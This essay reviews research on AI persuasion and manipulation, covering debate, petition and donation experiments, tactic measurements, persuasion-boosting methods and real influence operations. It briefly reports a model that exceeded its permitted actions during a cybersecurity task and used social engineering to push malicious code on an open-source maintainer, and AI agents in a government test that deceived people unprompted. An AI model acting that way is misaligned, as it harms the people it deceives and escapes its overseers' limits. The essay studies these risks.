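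The researchers went to unusual lengths to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and paid them £140 an hour. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which positions everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, held practice conversations, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

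| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. It also did better on each of the ten issues, and no individual debater or crowd worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human. This is a big change from 2021, when an earlier debating system couldn't match professional debaters.

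During two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (pp), which could easily be chance. On a like-for-like comparison, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, and nearly half of the drop came from the AI performing slightly worse in the second study.

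The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The website also disabled copying and pasting, and humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply, although real campaign staff could paste in answers they had prepared.

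The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume. The advantage is still real, because anyone who uses these models in a campaign will also get their speed. Even the slowed-down version matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, and an operator can run thousands of copies of it.

The human groups in the table also differed little. Debaters with years of training beat the best crowd workers by only about 1 pp. A short typed chat with a stranger probably gives great persuaders little chance to show their skill, though it is also possible that great persuaders don't exist. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes average professionals from the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. AI has passed the professional level in text, but no experiment has tested it against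 someone like Clinton in person. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they hired.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much of this persuasion was rational. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

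False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. At least some of the 13 percentage points therefore probably didn't come from rational persuasion, though they didn't necessarily come from deliberate deception either.

### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions, which takes more commitment than changing a rating. The causes included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. After a conversation that averaged seven minutes, willing participants could go to a separate site, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

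In the first experiment, which had 8,000 participants in September 2025, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, which had 9,950 participants in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. Because some people took part in both, the total number of participants was 14,779. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that signing rose from about 21% to about 40% among all 14,779, but only the second experiment had an increase that large.

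These experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is better than people at collecting signatures. The researchers instead compared their results with those of earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were comparable and often larger. The earlier studies differ so much that the comparison is only rough.

The researchers also instructed the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, and participants learned this only afterwards. By the Safety Report's definition, the experiment arguably tested manipulation for good causes, even if the models said nothing false.

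The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, which is the most awkward finding for the rest of the field. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could exist without being distinguishable from chance. Still, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 pp, against 23.7 pp for a mixture of all the strategies).

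One explanation is that the AI changed some people's minds and got others to act on what they already believed. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Most of the experiments in the Safety Report's table measured only opinions, so they would miss an increase in action among existing supporters, which may matter more to a campaign that needs its supporters to turn out.

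Hackenburg and Wagner's team directly compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK at persuading people to donate. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and the experiment used the same charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier studies, argued mainly by explaining what a donation achieves.

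Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Reports that the AI raised three times as much refer to these increases, not the total amount given. That ratio is fairly uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. But giving up part of a £1 bonus just after receiving it is a small sacrifice, and the result may not apply to a monthly direct debit.

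### Getting people to reveal secrets

Someone who wants to manipulate a person may first need to know something about them. The AI Security Institute reports in its review that AI models can infer hidden personal facts, which it tested in a study with 5,060 conversations. Gausen describes related experiments in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to find out what others are hiding. The researchers gave participants an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, but Gausen calls the models "superhuman" at extracting it anyway.

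These results are easier to interpret than changes of opinion because a guess about a fact is either right or wrong. But they don't measure persuasion, and people probably reveal a secret in a game more readily than a real one. The results are most relevant to fraud and phishing.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

None of the comparisons with human persuaders measured how often the AI used manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to measure this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

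The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and they treat it as harmful even when it fails. They therefore measured both how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. Their definition resembles the Safety Report's but is easier to apply, because a transcript shows tactics but not a person's awareness.

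Each study concerned public policy, investment or health. Participants chose between two invented investment funds, for example, or two invented food supplements. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

- In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as selling the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- In the second, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.
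- In the third, participants read one-sided information cards and didn't talk to an AI.

Afterwards, participants could act on their choice by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up some of their bonus. The petitions, charities and investments were fake, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it hadn't. The 8.8% rate is perhaps more worrying, because a company could cause this kind of manipulation by accident when it gives a chatbot something to sell.

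But more manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy studies, both versions of the AI were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to say they would sign a petition, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment studies, the version with manipulative instructions did better at strengthening beliefs but no better at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. In the health studies, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more beliefs than the other version or the cards, while the version without such instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

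The instructions to manipulate sometimes helped. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, so the evidence linking the frequency of tactics to success comes from one of the three subjects.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging an outside group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These results don't show that guilt is ineffective, because the researchers didn't assign tactics at random. A model may, for example, use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

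The weak results on health may be due more to the control condition than to the topic. Participants in the health studies found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of built-in safeguards on medical topics. The cards were also unusually effective in these studies, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. An AI that is less persuasive than a good set of reviews could still be more persuasive than an irrelevant chat, which is the comparison Hackenburg and colleagues used.

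Results from Britain and America may not apply elsewhere. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. As with the petitions, the effects on action didn't match the effects on opinion. Participants in India were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them became more convinced.

### Paid attention, one voice and little follow-up

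A randomised experiment is the best way to show that a conversation caused a change, but it is much less useful for showing how often such conversations happen. Researchers pay participants to finish the conversation, and people who would never agree to a political chat with a stranger don't take part. Both of Hackenburg's 2026 teams warn that it may be hard to get the same attention outside a paid survey.

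Participants in these experiments also hear only one side. During an election, someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot for ten minutes will also hear from relatives, newspapers and the other party, and any of them might undo the effect. The human persuaders are strangers to the participants, so the experiments can't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

Few researchers check whether the effect lasts. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did so in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 of about 4,000 participants responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect after about four and a half months.

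About 85% of the AI's effect disappeared, so a single conversation in spring would probably have little effect on a vote in autumn. But some of the effect of a 15-minute conversation lasted, and people who use chatbots may talk to them every day. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. One Institute trial followed people through four weeks of chats, but it studied attachment to AI companions, not political opinions.

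Experiments also largely cannot test manipulation that causes real harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", which researchers could not ethically inflict on participants. They used small stakes instead, and a person who risks a £1 bonus on an invented fund may be much more careful with a pension.

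Much of the strongest evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which supported the debater study, employs several of its authors, and provides the Safety Report's secretariat. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers registered the main experiments in advance and published the data behind their figures. But the Institute's policy prevents them from sharing most of the debater study's transcripts, because they contain personal details and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders have only 24 example conversations from which to judge whether the AI used argument or manipulation.

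In these experiments, researchers told the AI whom to persuade and of what. The Institute's review mentions a case from summer 2026 in which a model attempted persuasion without such instructions. The model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge, but it went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

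## Experiments on what makes an AI system more persuasive

The AI that beat champion debaters was told to argue with as much information as it could. The researchers chose that approach because it had worked best in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which both international reports rely on. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly compared AIs with each other to find out which features made the most difference to persuasiveness.

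They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a political statement before and after a chat with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. The 707 statements covered subjects from housing to national security. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The roughly 91,000 conversations lasted nine minutes on average, even though participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Averaged over every version tested, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. The participants weren't a representative sample of the UK, but weighting the results by age, sex and education made little difference.

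The abstract gives the main results as relative gains, which are hard to compare because their starting points differ. The table converts them to points.

| Change | Effect before | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | +2.9 pp | 48% |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | +3.6 pp | 52% |
| Ten times more training compute | 10.6 pp | +1.6 pp | 15% |
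| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 pp | +3.5 pp | 41% |
| Reward model, small Llama model | about 6 pp | about +3 pp | about 50% |
| Reward model, small and large Llama models | 7.3 pp | +2.3 pp | 32% |
| Reward model, leading companies' models | 9.8 pp | +0.6 pp | 6% |
| Instructions to use information | 8.3 pp | +2.3 pp | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 pp | +0.4 pp | 5% |

(The researchers give the first relative gain as 41%, which doesn't fit their own baseline: 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

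Conversation made a large difference, but some of the gain may come from the amount of material rather than the back-and-forth, because a nine-minute chat contains much more than a 200-word message. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, compared with about 15% after five to ten months in the debater study.

### Model size

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model's first, general training. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to persuasiveness against the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points on that line. The increase was about 1.8 points among open models to which they had given identical post-training, and 1.6 points across all the models.

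Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size was 0.3 percentage points (pp), with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) or Grok-3 (9.1 pp), although both are thought to be considerably larger.

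It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 percentage points in a direct comparison. The two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. On the trend line for all models, a developer would need roughly 160 times more compute to get the same gain from size alone. That figure is only illustrative, since companies keep the sizes of their models secret and the trend may not continue that far. But it suggests that an ordinary product update can change a model's persuasiveness more than a new generation of hardware can, and that change wouldn't trigger a rule that applied only above some amount of training compute.

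### Post-training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They first used fine-tuning, which meant training the models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasiveness by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The second method used a reward model, a separate AI that scores possible replies. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This worked well with the open Llama models but added little to the companies' models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

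The abstract of Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%" but doesn't identify the comparison. The result for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model that received this post-training, fits best. The reward model raised its persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, and 51% of 6 points is 3.1 points. None of the other post-training comparisons in the preprint's table comes as close. So the figure probably describes a weakly persuasive model that became reasonably persuasive, and the same method did far less for models that were already persuasive.

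The small model matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at about 9 percentage points. This finding underlies the UN Panel's warning that fine-tuned small models put AI-driven influence within reach of "virtually anyone". Kobi Hackenburg describes the result in similar terms in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). But fine-tuning the persuading model on successful conversations barely helped. The gain came from the reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations with human participants to train it.

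A political consultancy or a government could afford to copy this, but a lone troll probably couldn't unless somebody published a reward model for others to use. The small model also matched only an older version of GPT-4o, and the March 2025 version was still much more persuasive. But the researchers think they underestimated what a reward model can do, because theirs could choose only between drafts written under the same instructions.

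### Instructions and the amount of information

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, to present the issue in terms of the participant's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique in which canvassers listen without judgement and exchange personal experiences.

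The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points versus 8.3 for the basic version. The second-best instruction beat the basic version by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing both did worse than the basic version. Those techniques may still work well for human canvassers. People may see an AI as less empathetic, which would make it less effective as a sympathetic listener.

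The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in every conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with an additional 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among the companies' models.

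A correlation can't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction that produces more facts may also produce longer replies or a more confident tone. The debater study, which used newer models, came closer to testing this properly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 25 fewer claims per conversation and was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted version, although its conversations had about as many turns. That is 0.17 pp per lost claim, a little over half of what the *Science* results imply, so extra claims may matter less once a conversation already contains a dozen. But participants also had to wait longer for shorter replies, so the amount of information wasn't the only thing that changed.

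In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for a ballot measure in Massachusetts. When the researchers instead told a model not to use facts, it became much less persuasive, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both studies. Together with the debater study, this result makes it fairly likely that information is a cause of the models' persuasiveness.

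Hackenburg and colleagues see their results as support for the theory that new information moves most people in the same direction, whatever they believed before. Many political psychologists would have predicted a different result. In competing theories of motivated reasoning, people defend the views of their own group, so facts that contradict those views should have little influence. It is less clear why facts work so well for chatbots. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suspects that people consider machines less fallible than humans, as Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

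In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that participants respond to the quantity of arguments and not to their quality. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because the number and accuracy of claims are imperfect measures of an argument's quality. Information may also be important only for changing opinions, since giving facts was the weakest strategy for getting signatures in the petition experiments.

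### Personalisation

People have worried about personalised political messages at least since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's claims about targeting voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. The simplest gave the model the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. The other two added personal details such as age, party and ideology, and used them either in fine-tuning or in training the reward model. Personalisation added 0.4 pp on average, and no method added more than 1 pp.

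Lin and colleagues detected no benefit from personalisation in their election experiments. Some other studies found gains of about 3 percentage points, while others found none. For short political chats, the small estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from a far larger sample and several methods.

Even the models without personal information could respond to what participants typed, so every conversation was tailored to some extent. The experiments measured only the added benefit of knowing something about the person in advance. A few demographic facts are also much less than a company could learn from a year of someone's private chats, and neither study had access to such records.

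The UN Panel puts personalisation first when it describes AI as a toolkit for "personalized, real-time and adaptive persuasion", but the study it relies on most for its figures found that personalisation was the least important of the features tested.

### Persuasiveness against accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

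The features that made the AI more persuasive mostly made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasiveness | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use information, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | From 78% to 62% |
| Instructions to use information, GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | Higher | From 70% to 56% |
| Instructions to use information, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | Higher | From 82% to 72% |
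| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | No clear change | +4.9 pp |

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy did not hold among the open models with identical post-training, where larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. It appeared mainly among the companies' models, where newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The share for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower.

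David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, told Science News that a model that has to produce a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones.

The study also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, post-training and personalisation. Such an AI would move opinions by 15.9 percentage points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five. In a nine-minute conversation, the AI would make a new claim every 24 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them, so this would hardly be rational persuasion.

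Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, as warning that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to remain truthful. They suggest that models have more information on some subjects than on others.

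Counting false claims also misses some deception. Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can mislead by leaving things out even if all its claims are accurate.

### Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

The UN Panel states that false claims "proved as persuasive as true ones", but Bengio and colleagues treat this as unsettled in the Safety Report 2026. The Panel cites Lin and colleagues and a commentary by Argyle. It reports the commentary correctly, since Argyle writes that participants in both studies were just as likely to be persuaded by false information as by true.

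Hackenburg and colleagues themselves claim only to have found no evidence that more false claims meant more persuasion, once they had allowed for the total number of claims. When they instructed the largest Llama model to make things up, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 pp, which could be chance. These results count against the idea that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, but they don't establish that the two are equally persuasive, because a test can miss a real difference. The instruction was also a weak test, since it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp.

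Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, also notes in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain that both studies report that inaccuracy tends to rise with persuasiveness, but neither claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

The debater study's 2026 results on false claims and Costello's results on conspiracy theories favour the Panel's position. But the researchers in the debater study didn't randomly assign which claims would be false. A model might make up more claims about subjects that participants know little about, where any claim, true or false, would be more persuasive.

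On the *Science* study alone, Bengio and colleagues' cautious reading is the better one. With the later results included, false claims probably persuade about as well as true ones in a short chat, where participants have little chance to check them. Whether the two are exactly equal matters little for protecting the public, because even if false claims were only 80% as persuasive, a campaign that didn't care about accuracy would have little reason to remove them.

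### The UN Panel's other figures

The UN Panel reports that post-training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that prompting can "add a further 27%". Hackenburg and colleagues reported the two gains separately and didn't claim that they add up, though a reader of the Panel's report would naturally combine them and conclude that a model could become almost twice as persuasive (1.51 × 1.27 = 1.92). The 51% probably comes from one small model with and without the reward model, while the 27% is an average over many models with two different sets of instructions.

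The estimate for everything combined, 15.9 percentage points, is 69% above the average of 9.4. That average already includes many models with good instructions or extra post-training, so persuasiveness could still double from a weaker starting point. The Panel's broader conclusion, that persuasiveness depends heavily on how developers and operators configure a model, is well supported.

According to the Panel, between 15% and 40% of claims from "optimized models" were likely misinformation. The range comes from Argyle, who applies it to all the models in the *Science* study, including small ones that nobody had optimised for persuasion. For an AI built to be as persuasive as possible, the better figure is the 30% from the combined estimate. The Panel's wording implies that optimisation explains the whole range, but some of the models were just inaccurate.

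In its discussion of elections, the Panel reports that one persuasion-optimised model shifted "opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points". The closest result in the *Science* study is 26.1 pp, the estimated effect of the combined AI on people who initially disagreed with a statement. (The preprint has 26.5 pp, which fits the accompanying percentages better.) The number is about right, but "opposition voters" is misleading, because these people opposed a policy and the researchers didn't ask them to reconsider a party or a candidate. People who disagree also have more room to move toward agreement, and even the average version of the AI shifted them by 15.2 pp.

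Lin and colleagues studied voters and found smaller effects. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), conversations in the United States raised support for a presidential candidate by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved people by roughly 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Most of those who warmed to an opposing candidate still planned to vote as before.

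## Records of real influence campaigns and election cases

In the experiments, researchers recruited an audience and paid it to read or talk. People who run real influence operations have to find an audience and usually hide their involvement, so nobody has a complete record of their campaigns. The evidence comes from AI companies that ban accounts, social media companies that remove fake ones, governments, and researchers who collect examples. Each sees different parts of a campaign, and hardly any can tell whether it changed a vote.

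### AI companies' reports on banned accounts

OpenAI can read what people ask ChatGPT to do, which outsiders cannot. When its investigators find a group using the chatbot for covert propaganda, they close the accounts and often publish a description of the operation. In June 2025 they described a network, probably Chinese, whose operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and then replies to them, so that other people seemed to be joining in. The operators also had it draft a performance review explaining how they had set up and run the operation.

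Bengio and colleagues draw on such investigations when they write that AI providers have found little evidence that people widely shared this kind of content. Both reports they cite for this claim, from October 2024 and June 2025, come from a single provider, OpenAI. They also cite reports by Google and Anthropic, but only as examples of people trying to misuse the models.

OpenAI's investigators have judged the reach of influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a co-author of the October 2024 report, devised in 2020. An operation whose posts stay in one community on one platform is in the lowest of six categories. It moves up when the posts spread to other communities and platforms, and again when newspapers or celebrities repeat them. It reaches the top category if it provokes a government response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far content travels,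 so a post that people share to mock it can score as highly as one they believe.

Low reach in these reports doesn't prove that AI propaganda fails. OpenAI may have closed some accounts before they found an audience, and careful operators are presumably harder to catch. The company also can't monitor operators once they switch to a model that runs on their own computers. Linvill and Warren of Clemson University describe a likely example in *Digital Yard Signs* (2024). They found at least 686 accounts on X that used AI to reply to political posts, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republicans. The operator seems to have started with OpenAI's models and later moved to an uncensored version of Meta's open Llama model.

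### What operators gain from AI

Social media companies can see how a campaign's accounts behave and whether people respond to them. Writing as Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the company removed around 20 new covert operations in 2024. Most of the networks Meta has disrupted struggled to attract real followers, and some used fake likes to look more popular. According to Clegg, AI had given the operators only "incremental productivity and content-generation gains". Meta looks for suspicious behaviour, such as accounts that secretly work together, so better-written posts give an operator little protection.

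The largest of these operations is Doppelganger, a Russian network of fake websites, some of which imitate real newspapers and government agencies. Meta has published more than 6,000 of the network's domain names since 2022. The Atlantic Council (2024) reports that the operators used generative AI to make social media advertisements for some of the sites, and that the US Justice Department disrupted the operation in September 2024.

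AI can produce another advertisement in seconds, but the operators' main difficulty was getting people to see it. According to Clegg, Meta stopped the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to target Americans that October and November before any user saw them, and the operators largely stopped posting links to their sites on Meta's apps. But they stayed active on X and Telegram and quickly replaced many of the domains Meta had exposed.

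The most direct evidence of how AI changes propagandists' work comes from *Generative Propaganda* (2025), in which Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a single website with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted generative AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment using articles from both periods, the researchers found that the AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive than the earlier ones.

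The operators had therefore increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. AI may not explain the whole increase, because other things may have changed too, including the news itself. The survey also measured how people reacted to articles that researchers showed them, not how many readers the site attracted. The result is compatible with Clegg's "incremental" gains, since publishing more with the same staff raises productivity whether or not anyone reads the extra articles.

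People directed all of these operations and used AI as a tool. However, in a 2026 UK government test, AI agents tried to deceive real people without being told to.

### Government reports and incident databases

Governments can seize servers, follow payments and intercept messages, which companies can't. But they publish only part of what they find, and readers usually can't check it. Even Meta depends on them for some attributions. Clegg cites the US intelligence community's judgement that Russian-based operations were behind fictitious videos on X and Telegram about the US election.

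Bengio and colleagues judge it "likely" that AI contributed to influence operations between 2024 and 2025, because several sources report multiple actors using AI to scale up their work. The table behind this judgement combines government and company reports. For phishing and deepfakes, they choose "very likely" and give the further reason that the task is clearly within AI's capabilities.

The evidence for influence operations is thinner than the verdict suggests. Three of the five quotations come from companies. The fourth describes generative AI as a "low-cost option to create inauthentic content" for what EU officials call foreign information manipulation and interference. The fifth is a prediction that malign influence activities will grow in sophistication and volume.

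None of the five quotations gives a count of operations, and Bengio and colleagues report "sustained high levels", not a rise. AI may well have helped operators maintain that level, but the table doesn't show how much lower it would have been without AI.

Incident databases provide counts, but these are hard to interpret. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers events from news coverage. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart from it in which the monthly number of incidents involving AI-generated content has increased significantly since 2021. The category includes sexual deepfakes and other nonpolitical material. The number would also rise if newspapers covered deepfakes more often, even if there were no more deepfakes than before.

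Incident records also miss cases, because people and institutions often hesitate to report AI fraud out of embarrassment. The undercount is worse for covert campaigns, because operations that nobody exposes are never recorded as incidents.

### The 1% figure

According to Bengio and colleagues, only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, but they don't give a date or name a platform. The figure comes from a December 2024 post by Meta's Nick Clegg, which is a company statement, not a study. It covers Meta's services during that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the UK and the EU.

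Clegg claims that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. According to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), the ratings came from Meta's international fact-checking partners, which are outside organisations that review doubtful posts and judge whether they are false. Clegg gives no counts, so the figure could represent a hundred AI items or many thousands. He also doesn't explain how anyone decided that an item was AI-made. Fact-checkers probably recognise a fake video of a president more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot.

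The numerator and the denominator also seem to cover different subjects. Clegg counts AI items about elections, politics and social topics, but compares them with all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably includes miracle cures and celebrity hoaxes. If fact-checkers rated 100,000 items as misinformation, 40,000 of them were on those topics, and AI had produced 900 of the 40,000, Clegg's method would give 0.9%, although AI would account for 2.25% of the items on those topics.

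The figure is also a share of ratings, not of views, so a fake that 10 million people saw could count the same as one that 50 people saw. Many posts from covert operations are probably never counted, because Meta removes the networks for their behaviour without needing a fact-checker to rate each post.

The figure is still useful, because Meta's fact-checkers would surely have noticed if AI fakes had flooded Facebook in 2024, and even a share several times larger would be small. It supports the narrow conclusion that AI produced a small part of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined on Meta's platforms that year. It is a poor guide to 2026, because AI-generated images and video have improved greatly since. Meta can't easily repeat the measurement in the United States, because it ended its fact-checking programme there in 2025.

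Clegg also reports that in the month before the election, Meta rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of five leading American politicians. Demand was evidently high, though many of the requests may have been jokes, and one person can make hundreds.

### Attempts to count examples

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, describe how hard it was to count AI use in political campaigns. Their team at New York University asked political consultants and the public to send in examples. The consultants sent very few, perhaps because voters mostly dislike the technology. Research assistants then went through political advertisements in Meta's and Google's public archives, looking for a small grey "digitally created" label. They couldn't automate the search because the exportable data didn't include the label.

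One collection of AI use in elections has 71 examples. Some were famous, such as a fake phone call from President Biden and Donald Trump's largely satirical AI images. Others were obscure, including deceptively altered pictures from a candidate for governor and a voter pamphlet that someone had reportedly drafted with a language model. Most of the examples were not attempts to deceive voters. Three similar collections had fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University collection, which also included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017.

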